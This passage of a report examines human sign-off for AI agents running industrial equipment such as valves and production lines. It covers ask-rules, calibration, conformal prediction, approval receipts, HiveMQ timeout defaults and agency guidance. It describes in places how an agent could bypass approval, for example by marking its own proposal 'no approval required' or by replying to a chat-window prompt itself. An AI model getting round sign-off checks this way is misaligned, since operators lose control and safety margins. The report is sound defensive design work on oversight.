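| Send the same change to 1,000 devices | Low for each, possibly high in total | Slow if devices lose contact | A whole town | None directly, but an essential service is at stake | Sign-off, after a trial on a few devices |
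| Lock a fire door | Possible deaths | The lock opens in a second, but a death is permanent | Everyone inside | Freedom to leave | Take the action away from the agent |
| Stop a production line | Usually low for people, sometimes costly | Minutes to weeks | The line and whatever depends on it | Possible loss of wages | Advance approval to stop for danger, sign-off to restart |
| Do nothing as pressure climbs | As bad as the burst it allows | None after the burst | Several streets | None directly, but an essential service is at stake | Alert a person if the pressure stays high |

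The first two rows contain the same command. Suppose the new setpoint has a 1-in-1,000 chance of damaging any one device. If the devices fail for unrelated reasons, the utility should expect about one failure among the thousand. If any mistake in the change would affect every device in the same way, there will usually be no failures, but one time in a thousand all thousand devices will fail at once. The average is the same, but a repair crew can deal with one failure in a night, not a thousand. The utility can reduce the danger by trying the change on ten devices for a day before the operator signs off on the rest, though the trial will not reveal damage that takes a month to appear.

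Some actions should be impossible even with human sign-off. Suppose a building's agent suspects an intruder and asks a guard for permission to lock a fire door. Even a guard who judges the evidence of an intruder correctly cannot know whether a fire will start ten minutes later, so the designer should make the door open from the inside whatever the agent or the guard commands.

Stopping a production line is usually the safe choice, and waiting for approval would delay the stop when a worker's sleeve is caught in a roller. Restarting is more dangerous because someone may be reaching into the machine to clear a jam. Stopping can also be expensive. A packaging line may restart in minutes, but glass can solidify in a furnace that cools. The plant therefore has to decide for each line whether the agent needs approval to stop it, and decide separately whether it needs approval to restart it.

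Doing nothing is the hardest of the five to control. An approval checkpoint examines the agent's commands, and an agent that decides to wait sends none. In the Swedish kiln test, the simulated timber spoiled although the agent sent no forbidden command. To cover such cases, the utility needs a rule based on the state of the equipment. For example, separate software could alert the operator whenever the pressure has been above 6 bar for a minute and the agent has not acted.

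### A rule for asking

The tests help an engineer classify actions in advance. The agent also needs a rule that it can apply during the night shift. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives one with three conditions. The agent should hand the decision to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or if the action's cost exceeds a budget. For an action *a*, with estimated chance of success *p*, threshold τ, irreversible list *I*, cost *c*(*a*) and budget *B*, the rule is:

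ask if *p* < τ, or *a* ∈ *I*, or *c*(*a*) > *B*

Suppose an agent has a confidence threshold of 95% and a water budget of 200 cubic metres. If it is 97% confident that opening valve 3 to 30% will lower the pressure, and doing so would release 50 cubic metres, it can act without asking. It would have to ask before flushing chlorinated water into the river, even if it were 99% confident, because the discharge can't be undone and the engineer has listed flushing as an action that needs sign-off.

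Any one condition is enough to make the agent ask, so high confidence cannot outweigh irreversibility. The list and the budget are also easy to enforce in code outside the model, but the engineer has to define both carefully. The budget needs to be a running total, like the daily cap on valve 3, and it has to include a change's effects on every device that receives it. The rule omits rights, and the simplest fix is to add actions that affect rights to the list, even reversible ones. The rule also needs a separate trigger for inaction, since waiting uses none of the budget when the agent chooses it.

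The right threshold depends on the action. Suppose a wrong action costs *L* and asking the operator costs *k*. The expected cost of acting alone is (1 − *p*)*L*, so acting alone is cheaper when:

*p* > 1 − *k*/*L*

If asking an operator takes £20 of their time and a mistake costs £200, the agent should act alone only when its chance of success is above 90%. If a mistake costs £20,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. This calculation assumes that the operator answers correctly and in time, but it still shows that a single threshold for all actions will be too strict when mistakes cost little or too loose when they cost a lot.

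### Why stated confidence is a poor trigger

The calculation depends on *p*, and the easiest way to get *p* is to ask the model how confident it is. But when a language model writes "95% confident", the figure may not be based on how often it was right before. The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning the model is right in about 95% of the cases where it claims 95%.

Suppose the waterworks checks 200 past decisions for which the agent reported 95% confidence, and finds that only 160 of them, or 80%, were right. With a threshold of 90%, all 200 decisions would go ahead without human sign-off, and 40 would be wrong instead of the 10 that the waterworks would expect.

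The engineers could correct the scale by reading every "95%" as 80%. The agent would then ask about all 200 decisions, including the 160 it would have got right. This correction makes the stated confidence accurate on average, but a useful trigger must also separate the agent's right decisions from its wrong ones, and the correction does not help with that.

The average can also hide poor performance in some situations. Suppose the agent got 135 of 150 day-shift decisions right (90%), but only 25 of 50 night-shift decisions (50%). A corrected figure of 80% would be too low for the day shift and much too high for the night shift, when fewer people are awake to notice mistakes. The engineers should check calibration separately for each situation in which the agent will act alone.

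High thresholds require a lot of evidence. To be 95% sure that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the utility would need about 3,000 representative decisions without a mistake. A pumping station may not have that many pressure emergencies in its lifetime, so for expensive mistakes, the irreversible list and the budget are more dependable than a confidence threshold.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

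*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan how to follow spoken or written instructions. KnowNo uses the model's scores without assuming they are accurate. It applies conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's past errors to decide how many answers to keep. If only one possible action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks for help. The method is designed to reach a chosen level of success while asking as seldom as possible.

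A standard form of the technique would work like this at the waterworks:

1. The engineers collect 99 past situations and record the correct action in each. For each situation, the model gives every possible action a score between 0 and 1.
2. They calculate an error for each situation, *s* = 1 − (the model's score for the correct action). A model that gave the correct action 0.9 has an error of 0.1.
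3. They choose an acceptable miss rate, ε. Suppose it is 10%.
4. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where *N* is the number of situations and the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is the 90th. Suppose its value, *q*, is 0.75.
5. In each new situation, the agent keeps every action that scores at least 1 − *q*, which is 0.25.

One night the model gives 0.82 to opening the valve, 0.12 to slowing the pumps and 0.06 to waiting. Only opening the valve passes the 0.25 threshold, so the agent opens it. The next night the scores are 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15. Opening the valve and slowing the pumps both pass, so the agent asks the operator to choose between them. Waiting is also an option, so the agent may wait without asking only if waiting is the one action that passes.

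The scores do not have to be calibrated. If the model has often given the correct action a low score, *q* will be high, more actions will pass and the agent will ask more often.

### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set of remaining actions contains the correct one with probability at least 1 − ε, here 90%. This is because, if the new situation is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the correct action stays in the set. If the operator always picks the correct action when it is in the set, the agent and the operator together will get at least 90% of decisions right.

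The guarantee is an average over all decisions, including those for which the agent asks. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 decisions, acts alone in 600 and misses the correct action 100 times. All 100 misses could be among the 600, which would make the agent wrong in one of every six decisions that nobody checked. The utility should measure the error rate of the unattended decisions separately.

A guarantee for each step is also weaker than one for a whole task. If an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on complete tasks, but this requires data from many tasks.

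Solving the problem by choosing a smaller ε requires more data. With a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the calculation needs at least 999 past situations. With fewer, the position in step 4 is beyond the end of the list, so every action passes and the agent always asks.

Conformal prediction also gives every miss the same weight, so opening a valve a minute late counts as much as draining the reservoir. The method can replace the estimate of success, which is the first condition in Roitman's rule, but the agent still needs the list of irreversible actions and the budget.

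### How drift breaks the guarantee

The symmetry holds only while new situations resemble the old ones. At the waterworks, that could change when summer demand arrives, a crew replaces a pipe, or the supplier updates the model. Suppose the correct action used to score at least 0.25 in 90% of cases and now does so in only 70%. The real miss rate has risen from 10% to 30%, but the agent may not ask any more often, because it can be as confident about the wrong action as it used to be about the right one.

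A faulty sensor can have the same effect. If the pressure reading is 1 bar too low, waiting may look like the only sensible action. The agent will then wait without asking, since it has no sign that anything is uncertain.

One remedy is to keep adjusting *q* after the agent goes into service:

*q*<sub>new</sub> = *q* + η(*m* − ε)

Here *m* is 1 if the set missed the correct action and 0 otherwise, and η controls the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.05 and ε at 10%, each miss raises *q* by 0.045 and each success lowers it by 0.005. One miss and nine successes cancel out, so *q* settles only when the agent misses one time in ten. If changing conditions make misses more common, *q* rises and the agent asks more often. Over a long run, the miss rate returns to about 10% however conditions change, as long as the agent keeps every action in the set once *q* reaches 1.

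The adjustment requires someone to find out what the correct action was. The operator supplies that answer when the agent asks, but nobody does when the agent acts alone, and those are the decisions that matter most. The utility could have an engineer review a random sample of them each week, using a separate pressure gauge in case the agent's own sensor is wrong. The agent will still make some mistakes before *q* has been adjusted enough, so this remedy suits only actions whose mistakes the utility can tolerate.

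## How a sign-off works and what happens when nobody answers

At 2:10 one morning, the pressure at the pumping station is climbing, and the agent concludes that valve 3 should open to 60%. It has to ask the operator for approval to open the valve beyond 40%. The software around the AI model affects what happens next more than the model does.

### From proposal to action

The agent sends its proposal to a separate program, which holds it until someone answers. *From analytics to action* (Manditereza, 2026) describes one such design for HiveMQ, whose message brokers carry data between factory machines. The agent may publish proposals but has no permission to send commands to the controllers. Each proposal contains an identifying number, the current and proposed values, the reason, the agent's confidence and an expiry time. The broker discards proposals that are malformed or exceed the limits.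 A simple program called the bridge queues any proposal that needs approval and turns it into a command only after an operator confirms it.

In Manditereza's sample, however, the agent fills in the limits and the field that says whether approval is required. An agent that wrote "no approval required" beside a 60% opening would bypass the approval queue. The utility should store those fields in the broker or the bridge, where the agent cannot change them.

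In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose that one shared component handle all approvals, because rules that developers write separately into each agent's workflow become inconsistent. The component determines when to involve a person, which person to involve, what that person can do (approve, correct or only monitor) and which channel carries the request. The person to contact changes with every shift. In *Establishing Governance Frameworks for Agentic AI in Industrial Operations*, Manditereza recommends that each agent have a named owner who decides in advance who will receive its requests on each shift.

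The operator then needs enough information to judge the request. HiveMQ's *Respond to a Feedback Request* describes an approval screen that shows a question, the action with its target and parameters, the agent's confidence, the time remaining and what will happen when it runs out. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also recommends showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences. For valve 3, the screen might show both pressure readings, the flow meter, the volume of water that a 60% opening would release, and the alternatives of slowing the pumps or sending a technician. An operator who can only approve or reject may approve a poor action because doing nothing looks worse.

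*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that stores the exact command and its parameters while the request waits, and lets the agent work on other tasks. When the operator answers, the software records who answered, the decision, and the times of the request and the answer. It then drops the command or runs it. After running it, the software should check that the pressure falls.

### One approval for one action

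Fifteen of 21 production agent systems in a survey cited by *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) rely on some form of approval while the agent runs. The paper proposes testing whether someone who takes control of the agent is unable to produce the approval, and whether the approval covers exactly the action that the system carries out. A "reply yes to continue" prompt in the agent's chat window fails because anyone who can write in that window can reply. An approval message on the operator's phone can also fail if the agent writes the text, because the operator might approve "relieve pressure at the station" while the actual command opens the valve fully.

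Software can prevent this by attaching the approval to the command. *Loop Engineering* (2026), which concerns agents that write software, treats an approval as a receipt that the system can use once. The receipt is valid only if all of these are true:

- an authorized person issued it
- it matches the target
- the action is within its scope
- the version of the work is the one that the person approved
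- nobody has used it
- it has not expired

At the waterworks, the version could cover the valve's configuration and the agent's software. If either changes, the operator has to approve again, even if the request looks identical.

Limiting each approval to a single use matters at remote sites, where a poor connection can deliver a message twice. Suppose valve 3 is 40% open and the operator approves "open valve 3 by a further 20 percentage points". The bridge receives the approval, loses the connection and receives it again. Without the limit, the valve would open to 60% and then to 80%. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) avoids this by marking the approval as used before the first step of the action, so a retry cannot use it again.

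Conditions in the water main keep changing while the stored command waits for approval. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through the full set of checks again before it runs, because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. The equipment needs checking too, because if the pressure has fallen to 4 bar by the time the operator approves, opening the valve would only waste water.

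Not every change should cancel an approval. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give the example of a data file that an agent intends to publish. A routine audit entry and a failed quality check both change the file's version number, but only the failed check makes publishing it unsafe. When the action runs, they therefore test the facts that determine whether it is safe. For valve 3, a change in the pressure or the reservoir level could cancel the approval, but a new reading from the cabinet thermometer should not.

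Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often approvals go stale. They used recorded runs of five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher, and tested each approved action again eight simulator steps later. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable at first no longer were. They then gave each approval a lifetime based on how close the system was to its limit and how fast it was moving:

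lifetime = distance to the limit ÷ recent change per step

Suppose the operator's approval makes sense only while the reservoir is above 2 metres. If the level is 2.6 metres and falling by 2 centimetres a minute, the approval lasts 30 minutes. When Shraga and colleagues used lifetimes calculated this way, the share of stale approvals fell to between 0 and 1.8%. They also compared performance in one system, the sensor network, where variable lifetimes did not reduce it but a single fixed deadline did. Because they used automated checkers in place of people, and a simulator step has no fixed duration, the percentages are weak evidence for what would happen in a control room. They also acknowledge that an abrupt change, such as a burst pipe draining the reservoir, can make an approval unsafe before its calculated lifetime ends.

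### When the device is offline

If the connection fails when the agent needs an answer, the agent can hold the action, which works if delay does no harm. It can also ask someone on site, if the station has a screen or key switch that works without the network and can verify who is using it. A technician next to the pipe may notice that the mechanical gauge and the sensor show different readings, but may not know what a wide opening would do to the rest of the town.

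The agent can also use authority that someone granted earlier, such as the advance approval for openings up to 40%. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or piece of equipment, and making it easy to audit and revoke. Riskier operations should need fresh confirmation at intervals or be ineligible for standing approval. AWS rules out approving a whole type of operation without limiting its parameters.

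Revocation doesn't work on a device nobody can reach. If the connection fails at eleven and the chief engineer withdraws the permission at noon, the agent still has it. Only an expiry time stored at the station, checked against a clock the agent cannot change, will end it. The utility could make the permission lapse 24 hours after the last contact. But in a long outage the agent would then lose its authority to relieve the pressure while the operator still couldn't do so remotely. The utility has to weigh this for each permission, and might let the agent keep permission for the 40% opening for a week but lose permission for anything wider within an hour.

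A proposal can be out of date by the time a lost connection returns. In Manditereza's design, proposals pile up if the bridge fails, and the bridge evaluates them after it recovers. Without an expiry time, a valve opening proposed at 2:10 could happen at 6:00.

### HiveMQ's lanes and defaults

HiveMQ sells a product for building agents with these controls, and its documentation shows the choices a buyer faces. The agents run on the customer's own machines beside the message broker, according to HiveMQ's *Deploy an Orchestrator*, so they are edge agents. In November 2026, HiveMQ's *Act* still labelled the product a public preview.

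HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, as of August 2026, sorts actions into three lanes. In the *autonomous* lane, the agent acts without asking. In the *supervised* lane, it asks and waits, and if nobody answers, it takes the timeout action the engineer has set. In the *controlled* lane, it acts only after a person explicitly approves. Each kind of action also has a risk tier that suggests a lane. The examples below come from HiveMQ's *Act on Data*.

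| Tier | Lane that HiveMQ suggests | Typical actions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Autonomous | Recording a reading, announcing a machine's status |
| Medium | Supervised | Alerting staff, changing a configuration |
| High | Controlled | Changing a production database, opening a ticket |
| Critical | Controlled, without exception | Halting a production line, erasing records |

The tier depends on the kind of action, not its reach, so changing an alert threshold on one sensor has the same tier as changing it across a whole site. HiveMQ tells engineers to choose the lane by the action's widest possible effect. It also lets them move an action to a stricter lane when the agent's confidence is low, though how well this works depends on the model's calibration.

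A new agent uses none of these protections. By default, it carries out every action immediately without asking anyone, although HiveMQ's marketing page, *Put intelligence to work, under your control*, describes autonomy as "a dial you set, not a default".

Once an engineer has turned on approval, HiveMQ offers three timeout actions. *Continue* runs the action, *skip* leaves it out of the current cycle, and *reject* cancels it. The agent looks for a setting for the particular action, then for the lane, then for the agent as a whole. If it finds none, the built-in default is to continue after five minutes.

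The documentation is unclear about whether a controlled action can run when nobody answers. It says that nothing in the controlled lane runs without approval, but also that the agent-wide fallback covers every lane, and that fallback is initially set to continue. HiveMQ recommends setting the fallback to reject for controlled actions, and it is safer for an engineer to do this explicitly than to rely on the lane's name.

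HiveMQ's pages also contradict each other about the supervised lane. *Set Human Oversight* describes the agent as waiting for an answer, which lets the operator stop the action. *Respond to a Feedback Request* describes it as acting at once and asking afterwards whether that was right, so the operator can only comment. A buyer could test which description is correct, but should disconnect the equipment first. According to HiveMQ's *Deploy an Agent*, an agent in sandbox mode works from synthetic data but still executes real actions.

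For unstaffed hours, HiveMQ suggests notifying someone on call, running the agent only when staff are present, or setting a short timeout after which the action continues without approval. It reserves the timeout option for actions that can tolerate an unapproved run. Elsewhere on the same page, however, it suggests either that option or a move to the supervised lane for controlled actions at night. This would remove the protection from the most serious actions when nobody is watching. AWS instead advises passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or management, or falling back to something safe, typically by blocking the action.

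A connection outage can have the same effect as an operator who doesn't answer. HiveMQ's approvers normally answer through its platform, which the site reaches over an outbound connection. According to the documentation, the agent applies the timeout action itself, so an agent that keeps running during an outage would presumably continue after five minutes, just as it would if the approver hadn't answered.

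### The emergency stop that nobody answers

Rejecting on timeout is the obvious fix for requests to delete records, but it fails in one of HiveMQ's own examples. An agent on a production line finds that a measurement has failed its quality checks and requests permission for an emergency stop. The request is in the controlled lane, with a ten-minute timeout and the recommended setting of reject. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the faulty line keeps running.

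In the example, the operator can approve the stop, reject it and continue production, or send a technician first. The example labels both approving and rejecting as high risk. If the operator doesn't answer within ten minutes, the software takes one of those two high-risk options.

The harm from an unanswered request depends on the fault. Suppose the line makes 60 parts a minute and 12% are defective, a rate HiveMQ uses in another example. Ten minutes without an answer adds 72 defective parts. If they are bottle caps, the factory throws them away, but if they are brake parts and some get past inspection, people could die. The failed measurement might also be the first sign of a cracked blade, which would endanger anyone standing nearby. The agent may ask again in its next cycle, but that request will also go unanswered if nobody is in the control room.

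Refusal is a good default for most office software because it leaves things as they were, with an email unsent or a record unmoved. But a faulty machine can get worse while a request to stop it waits for an answer, and refusing the request lets the machine keep running. Shraga and colleagues make the same point about automated approvals, writing that "a no-op or held action is not inherently safe".

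A plant should rely on physical stop buttons and automatic interlocks for emergency stops, not on an AI agent, because they work without a sign-off. But many faults are too subtle to trip an interlock. For those, the timeout action determines what the line does when nobody answers a sign-off request.

### Choosing the timeout action

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that managed meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an assistant that had asked its user for a decision waited indefinitely, even while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistants act alone after five minutes without an answer, the same limit as HiveMQ's. One assistant timed out and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

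Their solution was to let an assistant gain time, for instance by postponing a meeting for 15 minutes while it waited for the user. This is disruptive, but less so than cancelling the meeting or leaving everyone waiting in the room. The industrial equivalent is to move the equipment to a safe state, where it can wait without causing harm. HiveMQ's list of timeout actions doesn't include this, so an engineer would have to set it up as a separate action that needs no approval.

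The table compares the possible responses to silence for four actions. Skip and reject share a column because they have the same immediate effect on the equipment, but only reject records a refusal.

| Action awaiting an answer | If it continues | If the agent skips or rejects it | Safe state | Best timeout action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trim a pump's speed to save energy | A small, reversible change | A slightly higher bill | Current speed | Skip, and reconsider with fresh readings |
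| Stop a line with a possibly dangerous fault | Lost production | Someone may get hurt | Stopped | Continue with the stop |
| Restart a line after a jam | The machine may crush a hand | Lost production | Stopped | Reject |
| Open valve 3 from 40% to 60% | Streets may lose their water | The pressure may keep rising | Valve at 40%, pumps slowed | Move to the safe state |

No single setting is right for all four. The engineer has to compare the harm of acting wrongly with the harm of failing to act. Let *p* be the chance that the action is needed, *A* the harm of taking it when it isn't, and *N* the harm of not taking it when it is. Acting on silence has the lower expected harm when:

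(1 − *p*)*A* < *pN*, or *p* > *A*/(*A* + *N*)

Suppose an unnecessary line stop costs £2,000, and letting a real fault run for the rest of the shift costs £500 in scrap. If nobody answers, the agent should stop the line only when the chance of a real fault is above 80%. If the fault could wreck a £50,000 machine, the threshold falls to about 4%. The engineer should estimate the chance of a real fault from records of how often such alarms were real, because the model's stated confidence may be wrong.

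A safe state can be better than either stopping the line or letting it run. If the chance of a real fault is 70% and the worst outcome is £500 of scrap, stopping the line has an expected cost of £600 (30% of £2,000), and letting it run has an expected cost of £350 (70% of £500). If the line can send its output to a holding area for £200 until someone inspects it, the engineer should choose that. A holding area wouldn't help if the fault could injure someone, and some equipment has no safe state. A ventilator, for example, can't safely stop or keep running on a faulty setting. For such equipment, the engineer has to choose the less harmful option or make sure that someone will always answer.

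The same comparison can set the length of the timeout. Scerri and colleagues weigh the quality of the person's decision against the agent's, the chance of a reply and the cost of waiting. If the two qualities don't change during the wait, their model implies that the agent should wait another minute as long as:

chance of a reply in that minute × how much better the person's decision would be > cost of one more minute's delay

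If there is a 10% chance that the operator will reply in the next minute, and the operator's decision is worth £3,000 more than the agent's, waiting that minute is worth £300. A dripping seal costs less than £300 per minute, so the agent should keep waiting. A flooding pump room may cost more, in which case the agent should apply the timeout action. The chance of a reply depends on how quickly people answer and how many other requests they have. HiveMQ's five-minute timeout may be too long for some requests and too short for others.

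### Whether silence is approval

According to HiveMQ, "continue" runs the action "as if a person approved it" when nobody answers a request. A sign-off needs a name and explicit approval, and an unanswered request provides neither.

Silence can suggest consent only if there is evidence that the operator read the request and understood it. If she understood that the valve would open in five minutes and did nothing, she arguably agreed. This is the veto arrangement at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Even then, she might still have been checking the pressure when the time ran out. HiveMQ warns that requests can expire overnight before anyone sees them, in which case silence is no evidence of consent.

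An action that runs because nobody answered may still have been approved in advance. Suppose the chief engineer compares the harms, decides that the line should stop if nobody answers within two minutes, and signs that rule. She, not the operator who was away from the desk, has approved every stop that meets that condition. If the action ran because nobody had changed the built-in setting, no one at the plant approved it, even in advance.

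The log should distinguish human decisions from timeouts. HiveMQ recommends the controlled lane with reject for actions that need a recorded human decision, because a timeout then records a refusal and "the record covers the decision either way". But neither a refusal nor an approval that the software generates is a human decision. HiveMQ also records that the request timed out, and an investigator would need that entry to tell an operator who refused from one who never saw the question. For an action that ran after nobody answered, the log should record the lack of an answer, which rule allowed the action, and who approved the rule.

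## The argument for approving every consequential action, and whether local agents are reliable enough without it

When a chief engineer signs a rule that stops a production line if nobody answers, she accepts that a serious action will sometimes happen without a sign-off. The opposing view is that it never should. The argument for that view has four premises:

1. Local AI agents err too often, or too unpredictably, for anyone to trust them where a mistake could do serious harm.
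2. There is time to ask, and someone to answer.
3. The person who answers will catch enough of the errors.
4. Someone must be answerable for the action, and only a sign-off secures that.

Therefore, no agent at the edge should take a consequential action without a sign-off.

The first three premises are all needed to support the argument about safety. Checking an agent's actions adds little safety if the agent is reliable, and none if the operator is asleep or agrees to everything. Premise 4 supports a separate argument about responsibility, which would apply even to an agent that never made a mistake.

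Premise 1 needs a standard for "too often", since people make mistakes too. The earlier comparison of costs, in which a mistake costs *L* and asking costs *k*, assumed that the operator always answers correctly. If she catches only a share *c* of the agent's errors, asking reduces the expected loss by *ceL*, where *e* is the agent's error rate. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

*e* > *k*/(*cL*)

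Suppose a mistaken valve opening costs £20,000, the operator would catch half of the mistakes, and asking for approval costs £50. The agent should ask first if it makes a mistake in more than one in 200 openings. An agent that is wrong once in 1,000 is reliable enough to act without asking, at least on cost. The threshold error rate would be higher if the operator sometimes rejected correct actions.

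### What the security agencies advise

The strongest official support comes from two sets of guidance. In December 2025, CISA and its eight partner agencies cited safety concerns and latency when they advised owners of critical infrastructure to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They also wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". Such models may be too unreliable for critical decisions, and they can hallucinate, producing false information that looks plausible.

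Neither passage goes as far as the argument's conclusion, because a limit on active control still allows some of it. Elsewhere the agencies advise "caution" with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also accept thresholds that bring in a person only at certain points. Their examples of AI in local controllers include small models that help keep equipment in a known safe state.

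The agencies use "safety" to mean only physical safety, so their passage on language models does not cover a decision that could ruin an expensive batch without hurting anyone. Where the passage does apply, a sign-off may not be enough, because an operator who approves an action based on a hallucinated reading has still made a decision on false information. Keeping the model out of the decision is more reliable.

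The second set of guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), is closer to the argument. Six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly produced it and released it on May 1, according to CISA (2026). It tells organisations to "Prevent agents from autonomously executing high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions those are. The examples, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, come from office computing, and the document refers readers to the December guidance for governance in industrial settings.

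Parts of the May guidance are stricter than the argument for approving every consequential action. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and an organisation that followed this strictly would have no consequential actions to approve. But it also recommends "graduated autonomy", in which an agent gains independence step by step under human oversight. The two recommendations are consistent if low-risk tasks are the starting point. The agencies say their caution suits a period when security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature.

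Later advice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), published in July, follows the same pattern. It recommends starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, while keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the Australian government, is more permissive. It lets government agencies keep a person either in the loop or on the loop. For irreversible or high-risk actions, it asks them to make human intervention possible, which does not necessarily require a person to approve those actions.

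All of the joint guidance is voluntary. The December document states that it imposes no requirements and overrides no legal obligations, and the May document is presented as general material, not legal advice. A utility would not break the law just by departing from either document, for example by letting its agent open a relief valve without human approval.

Some suppliers take a similar position. Siemens' *How Agentic AI Can Transform Industrial Operations* calls for human experts to keep "final review and approval authority", and Honeywell's Russ Ford favors keeping people in the loop for safety-critical decisions. Siemens also describes a future agent that starts corrective actions on a faulty production line, but doesn't explain which of those actions an expert would review beforehand.

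### Two alternatives to approving every action

Under graduated autonomy, a utility would test premise 1 instead of assuming it. Brendan Bonner describes one version in *Beyond Human in the Loop*, published by his employer, the network equipment company Extreme Networks. An agent begins by making suggestions. If these prove accurate over time, it may carry out actions that a person approves. If it then avoids repeated unsafe or blocked actions, it may act alone within set policies, and its scope can widen if it keeps to them.

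The waterworks could apply this to valve 3. However, a good record in easy conditions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in hard ones. An agent that has trimmed pump speeds correctly on 300 quiet nights has not shown that it can handle a burst main. Bonner's criteria also do not specify how many good decisions are enough, which depends on how much harm a bad one would do.

The other alternative is to supervise outcomes instead of single actions. The utility might tell the agent to keep the pressure between 3.5 and 5 bar and to release no more than 200 cubic metres of water a day. The agent would choose the valve movements, and the operator would watch the pressure and the volume released and step in if either went outside its limits. The operator could watch several stations this way, and would also notice when an agent did nothing or when many small changes added up, which she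 would miss if she approved one command at a time.

Bonner leans in this direction but doesn't fully argue for it. He expects people to "supervise systems rather than directly control them", and admits that he regularly clicks through routine approvals. But he wants to keep approval and improve it by adding a record of the limits the agent worked under, the data it used and the alternatives it considered. His essay is a vendor's opinion, and most of its examples come from software and computer networks.

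An operator who supervises outcomes will see some of them too late to correct them. She can restore pressure that has been low for ten minutes, but once a main has burst she can only limit the damage. Outcome supervision therefore suits actions whose effects develop slowly and are easy to reverse, and it cannot replace a sign-off for flushing chlorinated water into a river.

### How reliably small models issue commands

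Both alternatives depend on how reliable the agent is. A language-model agent acts by writing a command that other software carries out, and the small models that fit on edge hardware can be unreliable even at this. In *Beyond Fluent Generation*, Shahriar and Mastoi (2026) tested five models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The researchers wrote 100 requests for simple tools, such as a calculator or a weather service. Each request named the tool and supplied every value, so the model only had to copy them into JSON, a standard text format for data. Each model answered all the requests twice, once always choosing the most likely next piece of text and once with some randomness.

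Qwen2.5-1.5B did best, with 79 correct commands out of 100 when randomness was on. Three of the five models never got more than 7 right. These scores relied on a program that extracted the command from any surrounding text, because only 5 of the 1,000 replies were valid JSON as written.

An unreadable command is less dangerous than a readable wrong one, because software can reject the unreadable command and leave the valve where it is. With randomness on, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote 83 readable commands, of which 4 were wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote 54, of which 22 were wrong: 12 named the wrong tool, 7 left out a value and 3 contained an incorrect value. A format check can catch a missing value but may miss a well-formed command to the wrong valve.

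The averages also hid a complete failure on one type of request. With randomness turned off, Qwen2.5-1.5B got every calculation, task and email request right but every weather request wrong because of faulty formatting. If the relief valve had been in the weather service's place, the agent would still have scored 75% overall but could not have opened the valve.

These results are a poor guide to the best local agents of 2026. Shahriar and Mastoi tested models from 2023 and 2024 without training them to use tools, and ran them on an ordinary processor, not on edge boards. They point out that specialised training has improved small models' tool use, and that software can force a model's output into a valid format. Forcing a valid format would remove most of Qwen2.5-1.5B's errors in this test, but not the errors where its command was readable but wrong.

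A utility could instead run a compressed version of a larger model. A common method is quantization, which stores each of the model's numbers less precisely, for instance in 4 bits instead of 16. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured how compression affects agents' performance, using 15 models and 12 tasks. With 4-bit compression, performance at using tools and planning workflows fell by only 1% to 3%. Accuracy fell by 10% to 15% on what the paper calls real-world applications, which include simulated science experiments and text-based games.

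The gap matters because the second group of tasks is closer to running a pumping station, where the agent has to act, observe the result and act again. A buyer who tested only single commands might conclude that compression had done almost no harm. Dong and colleagues also found that compressed models were overconfident about some words and underconfident about others at the start of their answers, so an engineer who set a confidence threshold using the original model would have to recheck it on the compressed one.

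There is less evidence about language models that control equipment directly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* reports that researchers have mostly not analysed whether a plant stays stable when a language model changes its targets or switches its operating mode. An unstable system might swing between high and low pressure even if each command looked reasonable. The survey recommends certified filters that check every command before equipment moves. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) lets the model plan a recovery from a fault but gives it no authority to carry out the plan, and an external validator checks each proposal first. Both works accept the concern behind premise 1 but address it with software checks instead of human approval.

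### Failures that a better model would not prevent

An agent can also fail because something around the model changes. CISA and its partners list drift among the risks but don't estimate how often it leads to harm. Their warning is a reason to monitor an agent, but we can't use it to judge how reliable the agent is.

Sensor faults are harder to monitor, as the Swedish kiln test showed. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. An operator in a distant control room cannot observe the equipment directly, and her screen may show the same false reading the AI system received.

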